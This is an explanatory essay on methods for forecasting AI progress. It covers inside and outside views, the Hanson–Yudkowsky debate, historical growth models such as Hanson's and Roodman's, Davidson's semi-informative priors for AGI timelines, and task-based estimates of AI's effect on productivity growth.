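# Outside-view and inside-view forecasts of AI progress, and what asking AI researchers adds

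## What the inside view and the outside view are

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) work mostly from two bodies of evidence. One is the historical record of how fast economies have grown and how much earlier technologies changed them. The other is what the people who build AI say when asked. Either can support very different forecasts, depending mainly on whether the forecaster takes what psychologists call an inside view or an outside view. An inside view is a forecast based on the plan, mechanisms and obstacles of the case at hand. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out, leaving aside the details of this one. The terms come from research on why projects run late, where they had a fairly exact meaning, and are used somewhat more loosely in AI forecasting.

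### A textbook that took eight years

The standard illustration is a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells in *Beware the 'inside view'* about a misjudgement of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum, to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch and how they had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team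 slightly below average.

They carried on anyway. The book took another eight years, the ministry lost interest, and nobody used it. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a forum post, reproduces an earlier account from a 1993 paper. It adds that the people in the room had professional expertise in forecasting, and that none of them disputed the relevance of Fox's figures but they stopped discussing them.

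Fox had written down an optimistic guess minutes before he gave the figures that undermined it. He already knew those figures but had no reason to consult them when answering the first question. The story is weak evidence that outside views are accurate, because Fox was recalling a handful of teams and Kahneman calls the close match a fluke. The argument for outside views therefore needs a more general basis.

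### The planning fallacy and how to correct for it

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, separates two kinds of information that a forecaster may have. Singular information is about the particular case, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases came out, such as how novels generally sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional information.

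In schedules and budgets, this habit leads to the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long their projects will take despite long experience of overrunning. Kahneman and Tversky explain this partly by how small risks combine. A building goes up on time only if the deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large. (With ten independent hazards at 10% each, it is about 65%.) People who add some slack usually add too little, because they start from the original figure and stay near it. Wishful thinking sometimes contributes, but forecasters also make this error when they are penalized for underestimating.

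The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, measured this pattern in large public works. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002) compared forecast with actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, and rail projects overran by about 45% on average. The three researchers blamed deliberate understatement by promoters more than honest error, so these figures don't measure the planning fallacy alone. A reference class helps with either problem because it is based on what past projects actually cost, whatever the reason their forecasts were low.

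Reference-class forecasting turns this into a procedure. Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps:

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known or can be estimated. A broad class gives better statistics, and a narrow one gives a closer comparison.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class: its average and its spread.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate of the case in hand.
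4. Estimate how well such intuitions predict outcomes, as a correlation *r* between 0 and 1.
5. Pull the intuitive estimate towards the class average: corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average).

In their worked example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, where books of its type average 4,000. He believes he could pick the better seller out of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough estimate of *r*, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. The forecast would stay at 12,000 if his hunches were perfect, and would fall to 4,000, the pure outside view, if they were worthless and *r* were zero. The full procedure therefore keeps the insider's judgement but moves it toward the average for similar books.

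The same logic applies to the range around a forecast. Under standard assumptions, the width of the range for a single case equals the width for its class multiplied by √(1 − *r*²), so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%. Experts' own ranges are far too narrow. When people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters were an exception, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to their seeing many similar cases and getting quick feedback, neither of which people forecasting the arrival of human-level AI have had.

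In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. They also held that for some essentially unique questions, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, the expert has only singular information to go on.

Sometimes, though, a forecaster can find a reference class by forecasting a different quantity. For example, percentage cost overruns are easy to compare even between unlike products whose development costs are hard to compare. An expert asked to estimate an overrun is also more likely to remember past overruns, whereas one asked to estimate a cost will probably add up components.

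Writers for managers have been less cautious about applying the outside view to unique cases. A guide in McKinsey Quarterly acknowledges that choosing a reference class is partly an art, but advises executives to assume that even ground-breaking inventions have precedents. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether that holds for AI.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of self-improving AI. Their best-known exchange dates from 2008, but they were already debating on a mailing list in 2005. Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of events that the forecasters had called unprecedented, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that anyone who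 builds a reference class with a question in mind will build one that gives the answer they expect. He said the curriculum team's class worked because it was obvious. He thought there was no outside view for the arrival of AI.

In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), Hanson treated the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as past jumps in the growth rate, and inferred that another jump was perhaps already due. He also thought that the advantage of going first had shrunk with each transition, so a single AI in somebody's basement was unlikely to take over the world. He said people prefer inside views partly because these let them show off what they know, and he expected to hear many reasons why this case was an exception.

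Yudkowsky's *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a reply written a day later, argues that statistics of past cases predict the next case when the same kinds of causes produce all of them, as with textbook projects. When the causes differ, people choose different comparisons and have no way to settle which one applies. In the reply's imaginary dialogue, Plato argues that the dead must return to life because sleepers wake, but someone else could compare life to a candle burning down.

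By November the two were debating at length, in posts they later collected as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky gave a more careful account there of when each method works. The inside view works for engineers who understand every part of a moon rocket, because they can calculate its path before anyone has flown one. The outside view works better for tasks that people have done many times and usually misjudge. For something new, driven by new causes, he recommended what he called the weak inside view, which means reasoning about the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the support strongly favors one side. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the power of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. If better minds running a million times faster replaced them, chips ought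 to improve faster, though he would not say by how much.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008) objected that computers already helped to design chips, and that each generation of chips was harder to design than the last, so keeping the doubling time steady already required growing machine intelligence. He added that people who had planned on a departure from that trend had generally fared badly. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to take the disagreement further.

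Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. But Hanson also gave his own series a 25% to 50% chance of failing to continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky's objection to freely chosen reference classes seems right. He later sharpened it in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he called the problem "reference class tennis". One writer classed self-improving AI with prophecies of a new world, which had always failed. Hanson classed it with farming and industry, and Yudkowsky could as easily have classed it with the origin of life. Each class gives a different forecast, and the method provides no way to choose between them. Hanson responded that the two views are ends of a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions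 are. His response also has merit, because the weak inside view yields no dates or growth rates, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Yudkowsky also could not think of a historical case in which reasoning of his kind had competed directly with extrapolation. Anyone who needs a number has to get it from past cases or from a more detailed model.

### What people now mean by the terms

By 2021 forecasters of AI were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed what he had heard people use the phrase for:

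- reference-class forecasting itself, and looser analogies that pass for it
- extrapolating a trend, such as the growth of world output
- averaging the results of several methods, with weights chosen by intuition
- correcting for a suspected bias, in oneself or in others
- deferring to a large group, as in expert surveys or market prices
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
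- appealing to a prior probability, which may be no more than a hunch
- Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive

His list for "inside view" is just as mixed. It includes having a detailed causal model, having any model at all, deferring to a few trusted people, imagining the outcome in detail, using subject expertise, and extrapolating a trend while arguing why that trend is the one that matters. Cotra's model is also on this list.

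One of his examples of an inside view is a model in which AI progress depends on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In this model, the compute needed for a given ability falls a hundredfold each decade. This fall is called algorithmic progress. A forecaster can extrapolate either compute or algorithmic progress from past data, as in an outside view, but still needs an inside-view argument that these quantities drive AI progress.

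Kokotajlo objected that people trust everything else on the first list because reference classes have a good reputation. The evidence for outside views comes from tasks the same people do repeatedly, such as writing essays and Christmas shopping, and it doesn't support dismissing a forecast because it sounds strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, though this figure is rough because he was relying on his memory of conversations. He advised people to drop both terms and name the method they were using.

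One reviewer of the post disagreed, saying that the distinction had often improved his predictions and that misuse was a poor reason to give up a word. Another thought the lists reflected a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. That broader contrast may well be useful in conversation, but it lacks the experimental support that the narrow one has, and that support is the main reason to give outside views special weight.

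### The person and the question

The first of those lists includes deference to expert surveys, but a survey of AI researchers may be an average of inside views, even if it looks like an outside view to a reader who has set aside their own opinion. Each researcher may have answered by thinking about current systems and the remaining obstacles, as Kahneman's team did with its chapters. Averaging those answers doesn't produce a record of how similar cases turned out.

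Who makes a forecast therefore doesn't determine whether it is an inside or an outside view. A researcher who gives a date for human-level AI is normally giving an inside view. If the same researcher describes how far their field has moved in the last twenty years, somebody can use that as data for an outside view. Fox did both within a few minutes. Outsiders can also take the inside view, as an economist does when modelling which tasks machines will take over and in what order.

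Hanson's position depends on this separation. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), published by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, he called people with long experience of AI research the most reliable source on how close the field is to its goal. He trusted their sense of the range of problems still unsolved, but not their usual estimates of forty or fifty years, because those answers shift when the question changes. For years he had been asking researchers about past progress instead of when AI would arrive.

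Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, compared the results of the two questions. When asked for a date, researchers put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, but their answers about the previous twenty years implied a wait of centuries if progress continued at a steady pace. She listed nine explanations for the gap, including the inside view's optimism, a small sample, Hanson's influence on the people he talked to, and the chance that researchers had good reason to expect acceleration.

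Her list also included the possibility that the question about past progress is hopelessly hard to answer. Unlike a project's completion time, which anyone can look up afterwards, "a tenth of the way to human ability" is a judgement about the whole distance, including the part that nobody has travelled. A researcher therefore needs some inside view of what remains to give that figure.

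## Long-run growth and past technologies as reference classes

Forecasters have used the history of world output to predict everything from a gradual slowdown to an economy that doubles every two weeks. Estimates of that output go back to 10,000 BCE and, much more doubtfully, to a million years ago. This history looks like a safer basis for an outside view than researchers' opinions, because economists can estimate how much the world produced in 1500 or 1900 without judging how far AI still has to go. But a forecast based on it still depends on which period the forecaster chooses and what kind of curve they fit to it.

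### Steady growth in rich countries

Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with the United States, where income per person since 1870 follows nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The Great Depression is the only real exception. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all spread during that time, and none of them changed the growth rate for long. If AI has a similar effect, income per person in 2100 should be about five times what it was in 2020.

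This reference class has the best data, but steady growth of 2% a year doesn't show that each technology had a small effect. Growth might have slowed in the early twentieth century without electricity, and in the 1990s without computers. AI could likewise have a large effect and still only keep growth at 2%.

Even this short period can be extrapolated in more than one way. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, grows by a constant percentage. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argued that it grows by a constant amount. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points every year. Growth is 2% in the first year but only 1% fifty years later, when productivity has reached 200. At a constant 2%, it would have reached about 269. Philippon found that the yearly gain had increased only rarely,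 around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, added that professional forecasts of productivity also follow the additive pattern. If growth is additive, the percentage rate should decline slowly through the century unless AI brings another of those rare increases.

### Hanson's growth modes

When Hanson argued in 2008 that another jump in growth was perhaps due, he was drawing on calculations from about ten years earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output over two million years and described them as a few long periods of constant growth, which he called modes. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison. His preferred model gives these figures:

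| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings while dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry looks odd because the model allows a new mode to take over gradually. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a = 1, total output is the sum of the two. When a is large, the economy switches abruptly to the faster mode, and when a is close to zero, the transition is slow. Hanson's best fit put a at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and workers, and at 0.094 for industry, which worked alongside farming. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he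 inferred from this that the transition to industry was only half complete.

He assumed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes did. The hunting economy doubled about 150 times as fast as brain size had, the farming economy about 250 times as fast as hunting, and the industrial economy about 145 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 2.2, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. By the same reasoning, the new mode should arrive once industry has gone through as many doublings as an earlier mode did. Matching hunting or farming gives 1976 or 1996, which had both already passed. Matching brain growth gives 2072.

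Three ratios are very few to generalize from, and one of them isn't about economic output. The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials to the same data, with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred model. The plain sum implied a next doubling time between under three weeks and four years.

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the following century. World output grew 37-fold. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred model 22-fold, mainly because the latter put the transition to industry about forty years too late. He concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates. In his December 2000 revision, he said only that the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, but now with a doubling time of days.

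Growth since then has been slower than Hanson's preferred model implied, with the doubling time falling from 15 years towards 6.3. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that world output took about 19 years to double after 2000. He also found an apparent error in one of the two prehistoric population estimates Hanson had added. Its source gives half a million people, but the land area and population density it states multiply to about 9.7 million.

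### Roodman's model and infinite output

Roodman replaced the separate modes with a single process in which a larger economy always grows faster. A bigger population has more people to come up with ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once, so growth feeds on itself. The simplest equation for this is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is world output, t is time, and a and b are positive constants. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b were zero, the rate would be constant and growth would be exponential. With b above zero, the growth rate rises as output rises.

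Solving the equation takes one step. Dividing both sides by Y^(1+b) and integrating from a starting output Y0 gives

Y^(−b) = Y0^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side falls at a steady rate and reaches zero at t* = 1/(abY0^b). The left-hand side can reach zero only if Y is infinite. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, and unlike exponential growth, it reaches infinity in a finite time.

Roodman's preferred estimate of b is 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take about 14, 9 and 6 years, and the infinite series adds up to about 63 years.

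His full model adds a term for the gradual loss of what people have built up, and random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention can shift the whole later path. When he fits it to world output since 10,000 BCE, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Starting the data a million years ago instead gives a median of 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he uses a figure for every decade or every year after 1950. In his preferred version, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

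Roodman did not believe that last figure and treated the infinity as a sign that he was applying the model beyond its range. The model leaves out, among other things, people's choices between consuming and investing, and the limited supply of energy. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, simulated output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most likely cause of a large acceleration.

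Much of the ancient record rests on assumptions. The population figures for 10,000 BCE in one standard database have a stated error of plus or minus 100%. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no estimate of income per person, so he assumed that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling after the Black Death, although historians think incomes in Europe rose. Scaling all the old figures up or down within their stated uncertainty still leaves the median date between 2043 and 2050.

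The model's record with modern data is a bigger problem. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the same curve to world population, and it predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year. When Hanson tried a hyperbolic curve on world output in 2000, the best fit reached infinity in 2004. With Roodman's own method, extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moves the median date for reaching infinity from 2031 to 2047.

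In the simple equation, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(bg), where g is the current growth rate. For that to be 28 years from 2019, growth would already have to be about 6.5% a year, but world output had grown by about 3.7% a year since 2000. Using 3.7% instead moves the date to the late 2060s. Roodman found the same mismatch in his full model, with growth faster than predicted during the industrial revolution and increasingly slower than predicted since 1960. AI Impacts likewise found in *Historical economic growth trends* that growth over the last half-century lags very far behind the long-run trend.

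The result also depends on what he measures. The model gives a median date of 2175 when he applies it to population alone. When he uses world income per person instead, it predicts that income would become infinite before 6600 BCE.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson attributes the slowdown to a change in how population responds to output. The hyperbolic models assume that more output leads to more people, which was roughly true while food was scarce. More ideas raised output, extra output fed a larger population, and a larger population had more ideas. From about 1880, however, people in the richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier. Extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population, which broke the loop.

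He prefers what economists call semi-endogenous growth models for the period since 1900. In these models research drives growth, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. A simple version is

g = cL/A^β

where g is the growth rate of technology, L the number of researchers, A the level of technology already reached, and c a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. For g to stay constant, L must grow as fast as A^β, which happens when g = n/β, with n the growth rate of the research workforce. Roodman quotes an estimate of about 3 for β in the United States since 1930. At that value, researchers have to increase by 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1%.

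This fits the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially and income per person rose at a constant rate. The hyperbolic model predicts acceleration over the same years. Davidson gave a probability of about 75% that population growth is the ultimate source of the recent steady growth. If he is right, 2% growth is not a safe default either, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow substantially this century, and with fewer new researchers income growth should slow too.

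The same theory also implies that AI could speed up growth. If machines could replace people in both production and research, extra output could buy more machines, which would produce more ideas, and the loop would close again. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible. Used this way, Roodman's curve offers some evidence about what might happen after such machines exist, but it can't be used to predict when they will arrive, because it assumes that the loop has been running all along.

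Historians also disagree about whether the loop caused the earlier acceleration. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, tests whether the growth rate really rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming to the twentieth century. The main alternative is that growth was slow and fairly flat until a single transition around the industrial revolution, and Davidson cites Garfinkel as a supporter of a gradual version of this view. The economist Michael Kremer found evidence for the loop in five regions that had been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. But this is a small sample, and Eurasia also started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Growth in the nineteenth century was also faster than Roodman's model predicted, which is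 evidence against the loop.

Davidson thinks the loop probably mattered but wasn't the only factor. Nobody could extrapolate a date from a single past transition, so another would be harder to predict, but it could still happen.

### How long technologies take to spread

Growth figures don't show how long an economy takes to make use of an invention. The economic historian Paul David looked at this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when businesses had bought many computers but economists could find little effect on productivity. He pointed out that electricity had gone through the same phase. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882. In 1900 electric motors supplied only about a twentieth of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until around 1920.

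Factory layout explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners would scrap a working plant to get these benefits. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

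The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they regard as transformative. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, in which people and organizations change how they work. A model may improve greatly in a year, but a hospital still has to test the product, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, particularly where errors are dangerous.

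*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that people have been adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, even in professions where mistakes have serious consequences. This is a fair point about access, since using a chatbot doesn't require a new building. It is less clear that quick access leads to quick reorganization, and David's factory owners gained little from electricity until they had reorganized their factories.

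A stronger reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that an AI system able to do a whole job might also do much of the reorganization, whereas a motor could not plan the new factory. Or it might take an employee's place with little change around it. Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics came close to agreeing on this in a joint essay later in 2025. They accepted that AI would be a normal technology until what they called strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrived, and that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. So electricity is a reasonable reference class for AI as a tool, and the disagreement is mostly about how long AI will remain a tool.

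Forecasts from this class also differ from the others in what they predict. Someone can expect very capable AI by 2030 and still expect it to affect output slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under the researchers' direction, attributes part of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to people forecasting different things. Some forecast a technical capability, others its deployment, and others the transformation of society.

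### Counting the years without success

Another kind of outside view uses almost no history except that AI researchers have tried to build AGI and have not succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research became a field, who receives only yearly reports of how much effort went into building AGI and whether anyone succeeded. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

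The calculation starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an event when all we know is how often it has happened. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and gives the first trial a chance of one half. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is 20%. But the rule would also have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten years of research, which is far too high for such an ambitious project.

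Davidson kept the method and replaced the starting chance. Let p be the chance of success in the first year. In the version he favours, after n failed years the chance for the next year is

1/(n + 1/p)

With p = 1/300, the forecaster in effect starts with one success in 300 imaginary trials and adds each real failure to the total. By 2026 there have been 70 failures, so the chance for the next year is 1/370. Each further failure lowers it, to 1/371, 1/372 and so on. The chance of ten more failures in a row is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. This product simplifies to 369/379, which leaves about a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years.

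This answer depends almost entirely on p. With p = 1/100 the ten-year chance is 5.6%, and with p = 1/1,000 it is 0.9%. The seventy years without success make much less difference, since at p = 1/300 the chance for the first ten years of research would have been only 3.2%. Davidson concluded that the lack of success so far is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must be relying mostly on a belief that it was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

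Years may also be the wrong thing to count. If progress depends on effort, a year with many thousands of researchers should count for more than a year in the 1960s. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total researcher-years so far, or in the compute used to develop the largest systems. Both had been growing quickly and he expected that to continue, so the years up to 2036 contained far more trials than sixteen ordinary years would. The chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, rises accordingly:

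| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column counts from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable. A forecaster could argue that earlier failures are weak evidence because researchers lacked the necessary hardware.

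To get a single figure, Davidson gave 30% weight to each way of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusted these weights for the failures so far. The resulting probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he considered reasonable gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100. He said he had set the weights by intuition.

In a comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining the method, one reader argued that the "first trial" of AGI research is too unclear an idea to have a probability. Davidson agreed that research is not really a series of independent attempts. He compared his results with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chances of AGI differed greatly at first but were within a factor of two after a few decades, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to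 allow for there being only one. That answers the objection to treating research as repeated trials, but it doesn't help with choosing p, which Davidson regarded as the main source of uncertainty.

Davidson also designed the method to ignore partial progress. It counts every year without AGI as a complete failure, whether AI systems improved enormously that year or not at all. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since AI systems then were so far from AGI. A forecaster using the method now would have to judge again how far AI systems are from AGI.

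### Choosing the class

Choosing p raises Yudkowsky's objection to reference classes again, and the forecasts above make it easy to play what he called "reference class tennis". Someone who compares AI to electricity gets 2% growth and a long wait, someone who compares it to farming gets an economy that doubles in weeks, and someone who compares it to a growing population gets Roodman's curve. Each can give good reasons, but the reasons all concern how AI works, which an outside view was supposed to leave aside.

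Davidson responded by listing several classes that share some relevant feature with AGI, working out what each implies for p, and giving more weight to the more relevant ones. He illustrates this with invented figures. If researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within twenty years, p should be about 1/61. If inventions that automate a wide range of work come less than once a century, p should be below 1/100. If scientific fields have more than a 5% chance of reaching an ambitious goal within fifty years, p should be above about 1/950. Someone who thinks AGI is more like a large collection of hard problems than a single one might largely ignore the first figure and choose a value between the other two.

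Davidson used four reference classes for his actual estimate, which put p between 1/1,000 and 1/100. One class was technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of completion times leaves out projects that people abandoned or are still working on, so it probably makes success look quicker and more common than it is. Davidson called the arguments from all four classes fairly weak, and said that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

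Using several reference classes limits how much one convenient comparison can influence a forecast. But forecasters must still use judgement to weight the classes, and the classes may share errors. Hanson and Roodman disagree about the shape of growth, yet both relied largely on the same population estimates from 10,000 BCE to modern times. If those estimates are wrong, averaging the two forecasts won't correct the error.

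A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* usefully suggested checking the prior by applying it to other technologies in the same classes, such as treatments that extend life faster than people age, mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. A forecaster who gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036 should give these a similar chance if the effort behind them has been similar, or explain what makes AI different. That explanation will be an inside view, but the forecaster will at least have stated it.

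Another safeguard is to choose the class and the weights before working out what they imply, so that the forecaster can't pick them to suit an expected answer. Testing a method on old data helps less than it seems to, because the forecaster may already know what happened. Hanson, for example, knew how the twentieth century had gone when he chose his curves. Forecasts written down in advance are better evidence, but Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting still has too few resolved forecasts to judge its methods by.

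The growth models are easier to check, because they imply growth rates for years long before any explosion. In Hanson's preferred model, the economy's doubling time falls after 2000, and on Roodman's curve the world economy is growing at over 6% a year by about 2020. Up to 2019, the steady-growth class matched actual growth better than either. That is a reason to trust it for the next few years, though it would have looked just as good in the decades before any earlier acceleration.

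## Economic models of what AI can add to growth

Economists can forecast AI's effect on growth from the tasks people do at work, instead of comparing AI with electricity or farming. They estimate which tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each, then add up the savings across the economy. Most of these estimates lie between 0.07 and 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year. Other models assume that AI can also do research, and in some of them growth becomes many times faster than it is now.

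### From tasks to growth

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025). It uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain in TFP is roughly the share of GDP that comes from the affected tasks, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. The same calculation works for a single factory. If packaging makes up 10% of the factory's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, total costs fall by 2%.

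Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split each half of this product in two and replaced most of Acemoglu's figures with their own:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs in exposed tasks | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
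| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

Both columns use the same method, but they differ moderately on three inputs, and multiplying these together produces a tenfold difference in the result. Using the lowest value that Aghion and Bunel found in the literature for every input gives 0.07 points a year, and using the highest gives 1.24.

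The largest disagreement is over exposure. Acemoglu's figure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study that compared AI with the abilities each job requires and classed 60% of US tasks as exposed. That study didn't give the exposed tasks' share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel assumed it was similar to their share of all tasks.

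The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would be cheaper than people for that share of visual tasks at the prices of the time. Using that figure in a ten-year forecast assumes AI gets no cheaper for a decade. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate the share would reach about 50% after ten years in the study's projections.

To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averaged the gains from two experiments, 14% among customer-service staff and 40% among people doing professional writing and analysis. Aghion and Bunel used a later, higher figure of 25% for the customer-service staff and added an experiment with a 56% gain among programmers.

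Aghion and Bunel seem clearly right about falling costs, and changing that input alone raises Acemoglu's result to 0.15 points. Their exposure figure is harder to accept, because they apply savings from a few tasks that suited AI well to a much broader set of tasks, many of which probably suit it less. An estimate between theirs and Acemoglu's is therefore easier to defend than either, at least for the AI of 2023.

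### The capability judgement inside the estimate

Both estimates include an inside view of AI, because they rely on judgments about what it can do. Eloundou and colleagues used human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to judge which tasks a language model could speed up. The three productivity experiments that Aghion and Bunel averaged also date from 2023. An economist who uses these inputs for a forecast to 2034 assumes that the exposed tasks, and the saving on each, will stay much as they were in 2023. As AI improves, the forecast becomes outdated, even if its economics is sound.

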